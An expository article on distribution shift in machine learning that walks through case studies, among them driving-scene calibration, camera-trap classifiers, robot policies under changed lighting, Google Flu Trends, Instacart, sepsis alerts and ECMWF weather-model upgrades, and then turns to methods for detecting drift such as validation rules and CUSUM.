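Sun, Segu and colleagues measured confidence under changed conditions in *SHIFT* (2022), using simulated driving scenes and BDD100K, a collection of real driving video. They trained a network on clear daytime scenes to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They calculated its expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, a group of pixels with 95% confidence and 40% accuracy has a gap of 55 points.

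The error rose from 3.3% on a clear day to 64.7% at night in simulation, and from 9.6% to 48.6% on real video. The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but overconfidence is more likely because the network had become much less accurate at the task. Averaging several separately trained networks reduced the night-time error only to 36.9% in simulation and 39.8% on real video.

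Sun and colleagues conclude that calibration worsens with distance from the training conditions. Their real-world results support this less clearly than their simulated ones. On real video, calibration error was 9.7% in fog and 7.7% in rain, about the same as on a clear day, but 23.2% in partly cloudy scenes. Only night scenes showed an increase comparable to the one in simulation.

### Learning the background with the object

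Unfamiliar surroundings can cause failures unrelated to brightness, because training strengthens any cue that helps predict the label, and an object's usual surroundings are often a good cue. Suppose bobcats and coyotes are equally common in a set of wildlife photographs, and rocks appear behind 95% of the bobcats and 5% of the coyotes. Seeing rocks multiplies the odds of a bobcat by 19. If the animal's shape, which is hard to make out at night, multiplies them by 9, and the two cues are independent, the combined odds are 171 to 1, a probability of 99.4%.

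A camera at a new site then photographs a bobcat against grass. The shape still multiplies the odds of a bobcat by 9, but the missing rocks divide them by 19. The probability that it is a bobcat is now 32%, so the classifier labels the photo "coyote".

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) give the example of a commercial image-recognition service that labelled a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but did not include "cow" in its top five labels for a cow on a beach. They measured the effect using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when an animal's heat or movement triggers them. The background hardly changes between pictures from the same camera, and no photographer chooses the scene.

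The researchers randomly picked 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, with a total of 57,868 images covering 15 classes of animal. Ten of the locations supplied the 13,553 training images, all taken on even-numbered days. The researchers tested the classifier on images from odd-numbered days at those ten locations and on images from nine new locations in the same region. They used the remaining location to choose between versions of the model.

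The classifier got 19.1% of the animal images wrong at familiar locations and 41.0% wrong at new ones. It made some of these mistakes with high confidence. In one sequence of three pictures, it labeled a bobcat as a cat each time, with an average confidence of 82%.

Background was only part of the cause. When Beery and colleagues cropped each image to the animal, the error fell to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones, which was still more than twice as high. Cropped images keep the lighting, the viewing angle and the camera's image characteristics, and some of these cameras used infrared at night while others used a white flash. The mix of species also varied from site to site, though it was similar overall between the familiar and new locations.

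At new locations, performance fell less for detecting animals than for identifying their species. A detector that drew boxes around animals scored a mean average precision of about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones. When the researchers counted only its most confident box in each sequence of up to five frames, both figures were about 85%. Beery, Morris and Yang built on this difference in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) by combining a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small set of local labels. The 2018 images are still used to test models in new environments, for instance in *WildIng* (2026).

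### Losses in photographs and driving scenes

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) separated the effects of image quality from those of surroundings. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, takes the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels, and applies 15 kinds of damage at five strengths, including changes in brightness and contrast, blur, fog and several kinds of noise. ResNet-50, a common image network, got 23.9% of the undamaged photographs wrong. Schneider and colleagues put its error on the damaged ones at 60.8%.

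To compare kinds of damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

corruption error = 100 × (network's errors at all five strengths) / (AlexNet's errors at all five strengths).

ResNet-50 scored 57 for brightness, 71 for contrast and 80 for Gaussian noise, which is common in low light. Its average over all 15 corruptions was 76.7, where lower is better. Relative to AlexNet, it had improved most on brightness and much less on noise. A camera that raises its gain in a dark tunnel brightens the image but adds noise, which may hurt this network more than the brightening helps.

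Schneider and colleagues also tested networks without stored normalisation statistics. A version of ResNet-50 that calculates the mean and spread separately for each image scored 72.4, only slightly better than the 76.7 of the version with stored statistics (lower is better). Re-estimating the statistics from many similarly damaged images helps more.

For driving, Sun and colleagues tested networks for several tasks in a simulator, training each one on clear daytime scenes only. Higher scores are better:

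| Task and measure | Clear day | Dawn or dusk | Fog | Clear night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling pixels (mean overlap with the correct regions) | 83.6% | 60.8% | 62.4% | 42.8% |
| Detecting objects (mean average precision) | 46.9% | 37.3% | 21.0% | 15.4% |
| Tracking objects (multi-object tracking accuracy) | 56.2% | 44.7% | 25.0% | 16.5% |

The same change can affect one task far more than another. Fog more than halved the detection score but raised the depth estimation error only from 9.6 to 12.0. Night raised that error to 27.9. A driving system that monitors only one of these networks could therefore miss a failure in another.

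The losses in simulation followed the same pattern as those on BDD100K, and the networks ranked in the same order. However, the detectors that Sun and colleagues tested date from 2015 to 2018, and a network trained without any night scenes is an extreme case, since any carmaker would include night driving in its training data. The figures are better evidence of how much an unfamiliar condition can degrade detection than of how poorly current cars detect objects at night.

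### Robot policies under new lights, backgrounds and camera positions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Several of the models succeed more than 95% of the time on the unmodified tasks. When the researchers changed one factor at a time, the average success rate fell by 23 percentage points with a new background, 30 with new lighting and 62 with a new camera position.

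They then assembled a benchmark of 10,030 task variants. According to *DIVA* (2026), 1,142 of these change the lighting, 1,076 the background and 1,599 the camera. Under the standard rules, a policy trains only on the original scenes and attempts each variant once. With about a thousand attempts per factor, chance can explain a difference of two or three percentage points for most of the success rates in the table below, but not a difference of ten.

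The table gives success rates on this benchmark. It includes two newer policies, MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and the policy from *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Policy | Lighting | Background | Camera position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8.1% | 34.8% | 0.8% |
| π0 | 85.0% | 81.4% | 13.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 76.8% | 93.6% | 10.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with wrist camera | 88.7% | 93.3% | 56.4% |
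| MCF-Proto | 98.3% | 93.3% | 69.7% |
| *ΔWAM* | 86.8% | 94.1% | 60.9% |

Camera position is the hardest of the three because moving the camera changes which arm movement is correct for a given image. Suppose a policy has learned that an object 10 centimetres to the right in the image calls for a 10-centimetre movement to the robot's right. If someone turns the camera 30 degrees around the table, the correct movement points 30 degrees away from the learned one, and the gripper misses by 2 × 10 × sin 15° ≈ 5 centimetres. A knock or a loose mount could cause such a change instantly. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* reduces the problem by expressing movements in a local frame that depends on the current image, but three in ten attempts still failed.

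Fei and colleagues argue that lighting changes hurt some policies only modestly because those policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, whose close view changes less with the room's lighting. When they replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame, three policies still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. With both images black, success fell almost to zero.

A stronger lighting change can defeat that protection. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, added a spotlight of random colour, height and intensity to LIBERO. On one group of tasks, success for a policy called SmolVLA fell from 81.2% to 15.4%. When they instead searched for the most harmful spotlight settings, success fell to zero.

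In a repeat of the test on a physical arm with an outside camera and a wrist camera, the untreated SmolVLA picked up a ball and put it in a bin in 67.5% of attempts under normal light and in none of 40 under the spotlight. Both cameras had auto-exposure and automatic white balance switched on, but these corrections did not prevent the failure.

Coloured light is especially harmful when the task depends on colour. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) tested policies in a real workspace lit in blue, red, pink, green and warm white. Every policy performed noticeably worse on two tasks that required it to identify particular blocks.

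### Whether larger and more varied training sets solve the problem

Large models can still fail under unfamiliar lighting. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters, yet Watanabe and colleagues' optimised spotlight cut its success on one group of tasks from 84.0% to 1.6%. Some researchers nevertheless expect bigger models to overcome these failures. *RoboChallenge* (2025) claims that policies with billions of parameters are inherently more robust to disturbances. In its test, altering or partly covering the images in an input from a typical run hardly changed the policy's output. The test covered only one moment, however, and small errors in movement can accumulate over a run.

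The evidence that more training data makes a network robust is stronger than the evidence that a larger network does. On ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues compared two copies of the same network, one trained on ImageNet alone and the other first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The extra data lowered the average corruption error from 66.6 to 51.7. A larger network with the same extra data reached 45.7, still nearly half as many errors as AlexNet. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports a similar benefit for robots. Its policy held up well under new lighting and backgrounds without special training, which the paper attributes to the large pre-trained vision-language model at the policy's core.

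Varied training data can help even with camera position. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and lighting and background scores ended at about 94%, but success from unfamiliar starting positions of the arm rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same automated process generated the training and test scenes, so the gains show that a policy can learn kinds of variation its engineers anticipated.

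Adding more images from the same locations helps much less. In the camera-trap study, Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped images from each location, and accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, though they expected that many more than ten would narrow the gap.

Training on varied images can also teach a network to ignore information that the task needs. Watanabe and colleagues retrained SmolVLA on images with randomly altered colours. In simulation, the random spotlight then barely reduced its success rate, from 79.4% to 77.4%. But the retrained policy did equally well on grey images, which suggests that it had stopped using colour. When the physical arm had to choose between a red and a blue ball in normal light, its success rate was 78.8% before retraining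 and 48.8% after. In nine out of ten failures after retraining, it grasped the ball of the wrong colour.

The remedy was to vary brightness and saturation in training but leave hue unchanged. SmolVLA then chose and placed the right ball in 95.0% of attempts under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. A second policy, π0.5, succeeded in only 51.3% of attempts under normal light with the same change to training, compared with 47.5% without it. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that pre-training had already weakened its use of colour.

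Real changes also tend to happen together, so training on each one separately may not be enough. At a tunnel exit, for example, brightness, noise and background all change within a second. If new lighting alone preserves 90% of a policy's successes and a moved camera alone preserves 60%, both together would preserve 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each pair of changes with OpenVLA-OFT, and success was consistently lower than independence would predict.

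### When the light changes during a run

Almost all these tests set the conditions beforehand and keep them fixed. ImageNet-C consists of separate photographs, and LIBERO-Plus sets the light before each run. Watanabe and colleagues also kept their spotlight constant and left time-varying light for later work. Conditions do change during 600 of the sequences in *SHIFT*, but gradually. The shortest go from day to night and back in 20 seconds, and the researchers used them to study adaptation methods.

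Fixed conditions miss errors that outlast the change itself. A tracker, for example, usually blends each new measurement with its earlier estimate so that one bad frame does little harm:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × measurement.

Suppose glare distorts the outline of the car ahead for ten frames, so that its measured speed is 5 metres per second too high. By the tenth frame, the tracker's estimate is too high by 5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 3.3 metres per second. Once the glare ends, the measurements are correct again, but the error shrinks by only a tenth per frame and takes another 18 frames to fall below 0.5 metres per second. At 30 frames a second, a third of a second of glare corrupts the estimate for nearly a second.

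An error can affect a policy's later movements even if the policy has no memory. SmolVLA calculates its movements in batches of 50. If a robot carried out a whole batch at 30 movements a second, one bad frame would determine what it did for the next 1.7 seconds. By then the arm may be in a position that never occurred in training, and restoring the original lighting would not correct that.

*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how sudden changes in lighting affect simulated robots that follow written instructions through a house. The two models, SPOC and FLaRe, choose each action based on all the images so far, so a misleading image can influence every later step. The tasks were to find an object, to find and pick one up, and to visit every room. Li and colleagues counted how many runs that had succeeded in normal light failed when they changed the lighting.

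They first searched for the most harmful constant brightness, which made 60.4% of SPOC's previously successful object-finding runs and 47.3% of FLaRe's fail. They then let the attacker switch the light off and on during a run, at moments when this would turn the robot away from its goal. A single switch raised the failure rates only to 63.2% and 48.5%, but unlimited switching raised them to 96.2% and 52.7%.

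One switch raised the failure rate by 1 to 16 percentage points in every combination of model and task except one, which had already reached 100%. The timing of the switches mattered, but sometimes only a little. SPOC still failed on 85.9% of object-finding attempts when the attack made as many switches as the unlimited attack but at random times.

These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary light switch. The "on" setting was the most harmful brightness the search had found, and "off" meant no light at all. The models also choose actions partly at random, so some of the runs might have failed on a second attempt in normal light. In a preliminary test with 21 constant brightness levels and 200 runs at each, SPOC's success rate varied by almost ten percentage points with no clear trend, and this variation could be largely chance.

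*RobustVLA* (2025) describes another test with changes during a run, in which the light's direction jumps at random every three simulation steps. This constant flicker resembles emergency lights more than a tunnel exit. A test closer to the tunnel case would change the light once, at a moment chosen without regard to its effect, and count the steps until the robot's actions match those of an undisturbed run.

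## When web and hospital data change overnight

A sudden change in web data can affect every user of a system on the same day, because the users read the same news, visit the same site and may depend on the same data supplier. By contrast, glare at a tunnel exit affects only the cameras that pass through it.

People also produce much of the data, and they react to events that would not change what a camera records. News coverage of flu, for example, may lead readers to search for symptoms they do not have. People react to the model's output too. If a shop's software marks flour as scarce, some customers order extra and others give up on buying it, and both reactions become data for the next prediction.

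A large number of users is no protection against a shared change. Suppose a service measures the share of people who search for flu on a given day, using a sample of a million users, and the true share is 1%. If the users act independently, the typical random error is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0001,

or 0.01 percentage points. A news story that doubles the share to 2% moves the measurement by a full percentage point, a hundred times as much, and it would do the same to a sample of a billion.

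### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a service that estimated flu levels from Google searches. Google built it to predict the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Google could count searches immediately, while the CDC had to wait for surveillance reports from across the country.

People's search habits and the search engine itself then changed, while the model stayed fixed. A simplified version of such a model shows how much harm this can do. Let i be the share of people who are ill, a the chance that an ill person searches for flu, and b the chance that a healthy person does. The share of people who search is

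s = a × i + b × (1 − i),

so a model that has learned a and b from past seasons can calculate the level of illness as

i = (s − b) / (a − b).

Suppose 2% of people are ill, and the share who search is 30% among ill people (a) and 0.4% among healthy people (b). Then 0.99% of all people search, and the model correctly returns 2%. If worrying news raises b to 1%, the share of all people who search rises to 1.58%, and the model returns 4%. The estimate has doubled, although nobody else has fallen ill. This is an example of concept shift.

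*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) recounts that in February 2013 *Nature* reported that Google Flu Trends was predicting more than double the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. The problem apparently continued the next winter, since a companion paper on the 2013–2014 season is titled *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. The error became widely known only through a news report, although the CDC's figures had provided a way to check the estimates all along.

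The cause of the error is harder to establish than the error itself. Lazer and colleagues name two problems. "Big data hubris" is the assumption that a very large data set can replace traditional data, and "algorithm dynamics" are changes in the search engine and in how people use it. News coverage could have changed users' behavior, or Google could have changed its own product by adding a search feature, and one week's search total is not enough to tell which happened. In the example, a feature that prompted ill people to search more, raising a from 30% to about 59%, would also have produced an estimate of 4%.

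A longer comparison with CDC data could help separate these two explanations. Extra searches by healthy people add about two percentage points to the estimate at any time of year, while extra searches by ill people roughly double it. In a quiet week, when 0.5% of people are ill, the model would estimate about 2.5% in the first case and 1% in the second. Real data would be harder to interpret because both changes could happen together and either could be temporary.

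Lazer and colleagues consider the large errors mostly avoidable. They argue that the service "could have largely healed itself" by using information on its past errors, though they add that this would not replace continued evaluation. The simplest correction would halve this week's estimate if recent estimates had been twice the CDC's figures. This works well if the extra searches come from ill people. If they come from healthy people, halving the quiet week's 2.5% estimate still leaves 1.25%, two and a half times the true level.

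### Instacart's empty shelves

Instacart, a North American grocery delivery company, sends shoppers into stores to collect customers' orders. It doesn't own the stock, so it uses a model to estimate the chance that a shopper will find each item. The shoppers mark items as found or not found, and the model uses these records as labels. Instacart therefore soon learns whether a prediction was right.

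In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, customers began stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitiser, eggs and other staples. Mark Schaaf, Instacart's chief technology officer, recalls in the company's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* that the average basket grew by more than 35% in a month. Stores limited how much of some items each customer could buy, and the items in short supply kept changing, from hand sanitiser one week to flour the next.

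The model had been using the previous 30 days of records. A plain average over that period shows why it could not keep up. If shoppers used to find an item 95% of the time and now find it 20% of the time, the average after three days of shortage is

(27 × 95% + 3 × 20%) / 30 = 87.5%.

A customer would still see the item listed as very likely to be in stock. Instacart's model was more complex than an average, but it relied on the same outdated records.

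The best-known figure for the damage comes from *Fortune*, where *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the accuracy of "a metric used to evaluate how many items are found" fell from 93% to 61%. This could mean the model's accuracy or the share of ordered items that shoppers found. In his first-hand account, Schaaf gives no accuracy figure but says that at the beginning of March the company saw a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items being found. Vanian dates the problem from the middle of the month. A fall from 93% to 61% is 32 percentage points, or about a third, so both may be describing roughly the same measure.

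The found rate can fall even when the model correctly estimates each item's chance of being in stock. Suppose a store's page offers every item with at least a 60% chance. In a normal week, all the items that customers order have a 95% chance, so the found rate is 95%. During a shortage, half of the ordered items have a 95% chance and half have a 65% chance, so the found rate drops to 80%.

In a separate, later account of the pandemic, Instacart says the gap between predicted availability and what shoppers found grew because its model struggled to keep pace with changes in stock. Neither account gives the size of the gap, so 61% is not a reliable measure of the model's accuracy.

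According to Vanian, the falling metric alerted the engineers, who then based the predictions on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks and ran the model every hour instead of every three hours. Schaaf says they cut the data from 30 days to a week or even three days and doubled how often the model ran, which implies that it had run every two hours before. By June 2020 the metric in Vanian's article had recovered to about 85%.

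Instacart also put badges on items that were likely to be out of stock and removed some items from search results, so a customer looking for baking yeast in early April might not have found any listed. The company later described another measure, adjusting the threshold at which an item counts as available. In the shortage example, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% would restore the found rate to 95% without retraining, but customers could no longer order items that shoppers would have found 65% of the time.

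Hiding items may also slow the model's recovery. If customers can't see yeast, few will order it, and shoppers will rarely record that it is back on the shelf. Instacart later added a button that lets customers request an item that is running low. The company introduced it to set expectations, but each request that sends a shopper to look for the item also produces a new label.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

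Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals try to catch early. Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. The researcher Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan news release *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score represents the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The university's hospital raised an alert when the score reached 6, and many others used 5 or 6.

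In spring 2020, hospitals cancelled planned operations to make room for patients with COVID-19. The remaining patients were on average much sicker, and many had a disease that did not exist when the sepsis model's developers collected their data. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured how the number of alerts changed. They collected scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020 and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

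| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

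Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, patient numbers fell by 35% and alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled. Larger hospitals generally followed this pattern, while smaller ones varied more.

The share rose partly because the hospitals had fewer patients. If they had lost only patients who would never have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have given a share of 14%. The first week after the first case looks much like this, with 13% fewer patients than the week before and almost the same number of alerts. From the second week to the third, however, the number of patients fell by only 3% while alerts rose by 31%. The drop in patients cannot explain that increase, so the patients in hospital must have been scoring higher.

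Higher scores could still have been correct. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 with a true sepsis risk of 10% and 900 with a risk of 1%, and its model estimates both risks perfectly. With a threshold of 6, the model raises 100 alerts, and about 10 of those patients develop sepsis. The hospital then sends home 400 low-risk patients and admits 50 more high-risk ones. It now has 35% fewer patients and 50% more alerts, but about one in ten alerts still precedes sepsis.

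Now suppose the 50 new patients have a viral illness that raises their scores, while their true risk of sepsis is only 1%. The hospital again gets 150 alerts, but only 10 or 11 (7%) precede sepsis. A chart of daily alerts would look identical in both cases. To tell them apart, the hospital has to find out which patients developed sepsis.

Wong, Cao and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, and they leave both explanations open. They note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, which makes a real rise in risk plausible. Measuring accuracy takes a different sort of study, one that a hospital in the middle of a surge has little time to wait for. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), for example, examined the same model over 38,455 hospital stays,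 7% of which involved sepsis.

Even correct alerts may have become less useful. Many hospitals designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infection, and Wong, Cao and colleagues note that this response may not suit a patient with COVID-19. Staff were also under strain, so an alert rate that nurses could handle in January might have been too high in April, however accurate the alerts were.

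Singh says nurses on the wards at the University of Michigan reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. By then, alerts across all 24 hospitals were 43% to 55% above their level three weeks before the first case.

The pause relieved the nurses at once, but it also stopped any correct warnings. The harm from losing those is hard to estimate. Wong, Cao and colleagues observe that no sepsis warning system had been shown to reliably improve patients' outcomes, so the hospital may have lost little.

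### Weather models after an upgrade

A data feed can also change when nothing has happened to the people or places it describes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based forecasting system, the IFS, and a learned model, the AIFS. Both start from an "analysis", an estimate of current global conditions that the IFS produces by combining observations with its own physics. When ECMWF upgrades the IFS to a new version, called a cycle, the AIFS can receive different inputs for the same weather.

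The AIFS learns mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made with the 2016 cycle of the IFS. ERA5 has a resolution of about 31 kilometres, compared with about 9 for the current analysis. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes a longer-range version of the model, warns that such differences can cause a distribution shift. Engineers reduce the shift by fine-tuning the model on analyses from recent years at the end of training. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a comparison of learned weather models, found very similar scores whether forecasts started from ERA5 or from the live analysis, and called the shift manageable.

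ECMWF began running the AIFS as an official forecasting system on 25 February 2025, with soil moisture among its new inputs. Pinnington (2026) reports in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* that the system did very well at first but then began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF staff nicknamed the problem "rain pox". According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, the false rain kept appearing at the same places, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia, even under cloudless skies. It usually amounted to 1 or 2 millimetres a day but could reach 25.

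Pinnington traces the false rain to a new IFS cycle that changed the soil-moisture inputs. Rain makes soil wet, so the two are correlated in the training data, and the AIFS had learned to use soil moisture to forecast rain in a way that made no physical sense. Like a wildlife classifier that relies on the rocks behind a bobcat, the AIFS was using a shortcut, which did little visible harm until the inputs changed.

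ECMWF made an emergency fix to the soil-moisture fields in the IFS on 14 May, and later apologised to users for not telling them sooner (ECMWF, 2025). It also retrained the AIFS, giving soil moisture a hundredth of its previous weight in the training objective. The new model, version 1.1, was about as accurate as the old one and no longer produced the spots of rain. ECMWF (2025) gives its start date as 31 July, but *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) gives 27 August.

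Before the next upgrade, from cycle 49r1 to 50r1, ECMWF tested the learned models. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) ran the AIFS and four models from outside companies on weather from 21 January to 20 March 2026. Each model made one set of forecasts from the old analysis and another from the new one. The researchers scored upper-air forecasts against the analysis that had supplied the inputs, and surface forecasts against weather-station observations.

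The upgrade made the physics-based forecasts better, but none of the learned models improved overall. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet performed about as well as before, while Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the AIFS got worse. GraphCast's mean temperature error over the whole northern hemisphere was much the same with either analysis, but its six-day forecasts became colder and less accurate over north-eastern Europe and Russia. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that a change in how the new cycle handles sea ice could be responsible.

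The three models that got worse were the fine-tuned ones. To see how fine-tuning could make forecasts worse, suppose the old analysis was half a degree too warm over some region, and a model learned during fine-tuning to subtract half a degree. If the new cycle removes the warm bias, the model still subtracts half a degree, so its forecasts become half a degree too cold. A model without fine-tuning does not make this error because it never learned the correction. This explanation fits the pattern, but five models are too few to rule out other differences in design as the cause.

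This complicates earlier advice from Moldovan and colleagues, who recommended regular fine-tuning on recent analyses because it helps models adapt to new IFS cycles. Both findings can be true, since fine-tuning improves forecasts for the cycles in its data and can also make a model more dependent on them. Engineers therefore have to repeat it for each new cycle, ideally before the switch.

*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF adapted its AIFS forecasting model to a new cycle, using five months of data from the cycle's early versions. When ECMWF fine-tuned the model on these data alone as a last step, it either overfitted the small sample or failed to learn the new behaviour, depending on how fast ECMWF let it change. Mixing the new data with several years of older analyses worked better and produced AIFS version 2, which made better forecasts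 from the new analysis than version 1.1 did.

Some losses remained. For air temperature two metres above the Arctic surface, version 2 with the new analysis had errors up to 30% larger than version 1.1 with the old one. Chantry and colleagues conclude that version 2 had not fully learned the effects of how the new cycle treats snow on sea ice. However, they scored each version against the analysis it started from, so the upgrade changed the standard of comparison along with the inputs. The losses were less evident when they compared the forecasts with observations.

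ECMWF switched both systems on 12 May 2026. It says it could not keep the earlier AIFS ensemble, a version that produces many forecasts at once, because it performed worse on test data from the new cycle. ECMWF stopped running the four outside models the same day, partly because of the upgrade, but also because it considered them increasingly out of date and two of them did not forecast rain.

Other organisations run their own learned models on ECMWF's analysis, and Ben Bouallègue and colleagues expect those with fine-tuned models to see similar effects. These organisations would have seen nothing unusual in the weather that day, but they had an advantage over Instacart and the hospitals because ECMWF had announced the date of the change and released test data beforehand.

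## Detecting a change while the stream is running

ECMWF told its users in advance when their data would change, but most changes come without notice. An operator has to detect them from the stream itself. The operator can monitor whether each input is valid, how the inputs are distributed, what the model outputs and, once labels arrive, how often the model is wrong.

| What the operator monitors | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift with unchanged inputs |
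|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of each input | If values become invalid | If values become invalid | Undetectable |
| Distribution of the inputs | Detectable | Usually detectable | Undetectable |
| Distribution of the outputs | If the outputs change | Usually detectable | Undetectable |
| Errors, after labels arrive | If the error rate changes | If the error rate changes | If the error rate changes |

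In the last column, the inputs have the same distribution before and after the shift, and so do the outputs, because a fixed model calculates them from the inputs. In the earlier example of a lane reversed for the evening rush, a million more unlabelled frames would not reveal the change.

Many real concept shifts also change the inputs, but the change in inputs may not be enough to identify them. In the earlier flu example, a monitor would detect the rise in searches after worrying news, but a doubling of flu cases would have caused the same rise.

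### Rule checks on each input

Fixed rules are the simplest checks, and some need only a single reading. If a hospital's rule accepts body temperatures from 90 to 110 degrees Fahrenheit, a switch to Celsius triggers an alarm at the first patient, because a reading such as 38.9 is out of range. A looser rule that starts at 32 degrees would miss the switch. Unit changes are harder to detect in speed data, since 50 miles per hour becomes 80 kilometres per hour and both numbers are plausible speeds. An engineer can catch that change by comparing two sources, such as wheel speed and satellite positioning, because their ratio would jump from 1 to 1.6.

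A frozen sensor keeps repeating a plausible value. Noise makes consecutive frames from a working camera differ slightly, so several identical frames in a row suggest the feed has stopped. A hospital thermometer that rounds to a tenth of a degree may correctly repeat a value for an hour, so a check for frozen readings has to allow longer repeats from it.

In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Breck and colleagues (2019) give an example based on a real outage at Google. An engineer's code change introduces a bug that sets one whole-number feature to −1 in part of the live data. Since −1 is a valid whole number, nothing crashes, and the model keeps making predictions, but they are less accurate. The company trains the next model on logged live data, so the faulty values also enter the training data. A rule that the feature cannot be negative would stop the fault at the start. Google's validation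 system applies such checks to several petabytes of data a day for hundreds of product teams.

Missing values are harder to judge when some are normal. A taxi fare, for instance, includes a toll only on some trips. Uber's *D3* (2023) describes how one fare component disappeared from 10% of sessions in major US cities after an experiment changed how the company's app logged fares. Uber used the data to train its pricing models. A data scientist found the gap by hand after 45 days.

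Uber built the Dataset Drift Detector, or D3. Once a day, it calculates statistics for each important column of a dataset, such as the share of missing values, the median and the standard deviation. A forecasting model trained on the previous 90 days predicts a range for each statistic, and a value well outside that range triggers an alert. The forecast allows for seasonal patterns, so an ordinary weekend should not trigger one.

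D3 can also calculate these statistics for each city or app version. Suppose a city with 1% of all sessions loses a field in half of them. The overall share of missing values rises by half a percentage point, while the city's own share rises by 50 points. But smaller groups provide less data, which makes false alerts more likely.

Uber reports that D3, which monitors more than 300 datasets, detects problems in two days on average, more than 20 times faster than before. That ratio appears to compare an average with a single incident that took 45 days to detect, so the typical gain may be smaller. It also rests on few cases, since Uber counted only "more than 6" production faults found so far.

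False alerts limit how sensitive such a system can be. Uber estimates that covering its most important datasets takes over 100,000 monitors. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alert per day, staff would receive about 100 false alerts a day. Uber therefore sets its alert limits wider than the forecast's range and switches off alerts for statistics that fluctuate too much to predict. A real fault in the data behind those statistics could go unnoticed.

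### CUSUM and the cost of avoiding false alarms

A car needs a warning within seconds, and most lighting changes don't violate any validation rule. For example, a frame with a mean brightness of 0.05 is valid at night. To detect a change, software has to judge whether a run of frames would be too unlikely if conditions were still normal.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence one reading at a time. It needs two distributions, f₀ for readings before the change and f₁ for readings after it. The score starts at zero, and each reading x updates it:

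Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ))).

The logarithm is positive when a reading is more likely after the change and negative when it is more likely before. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

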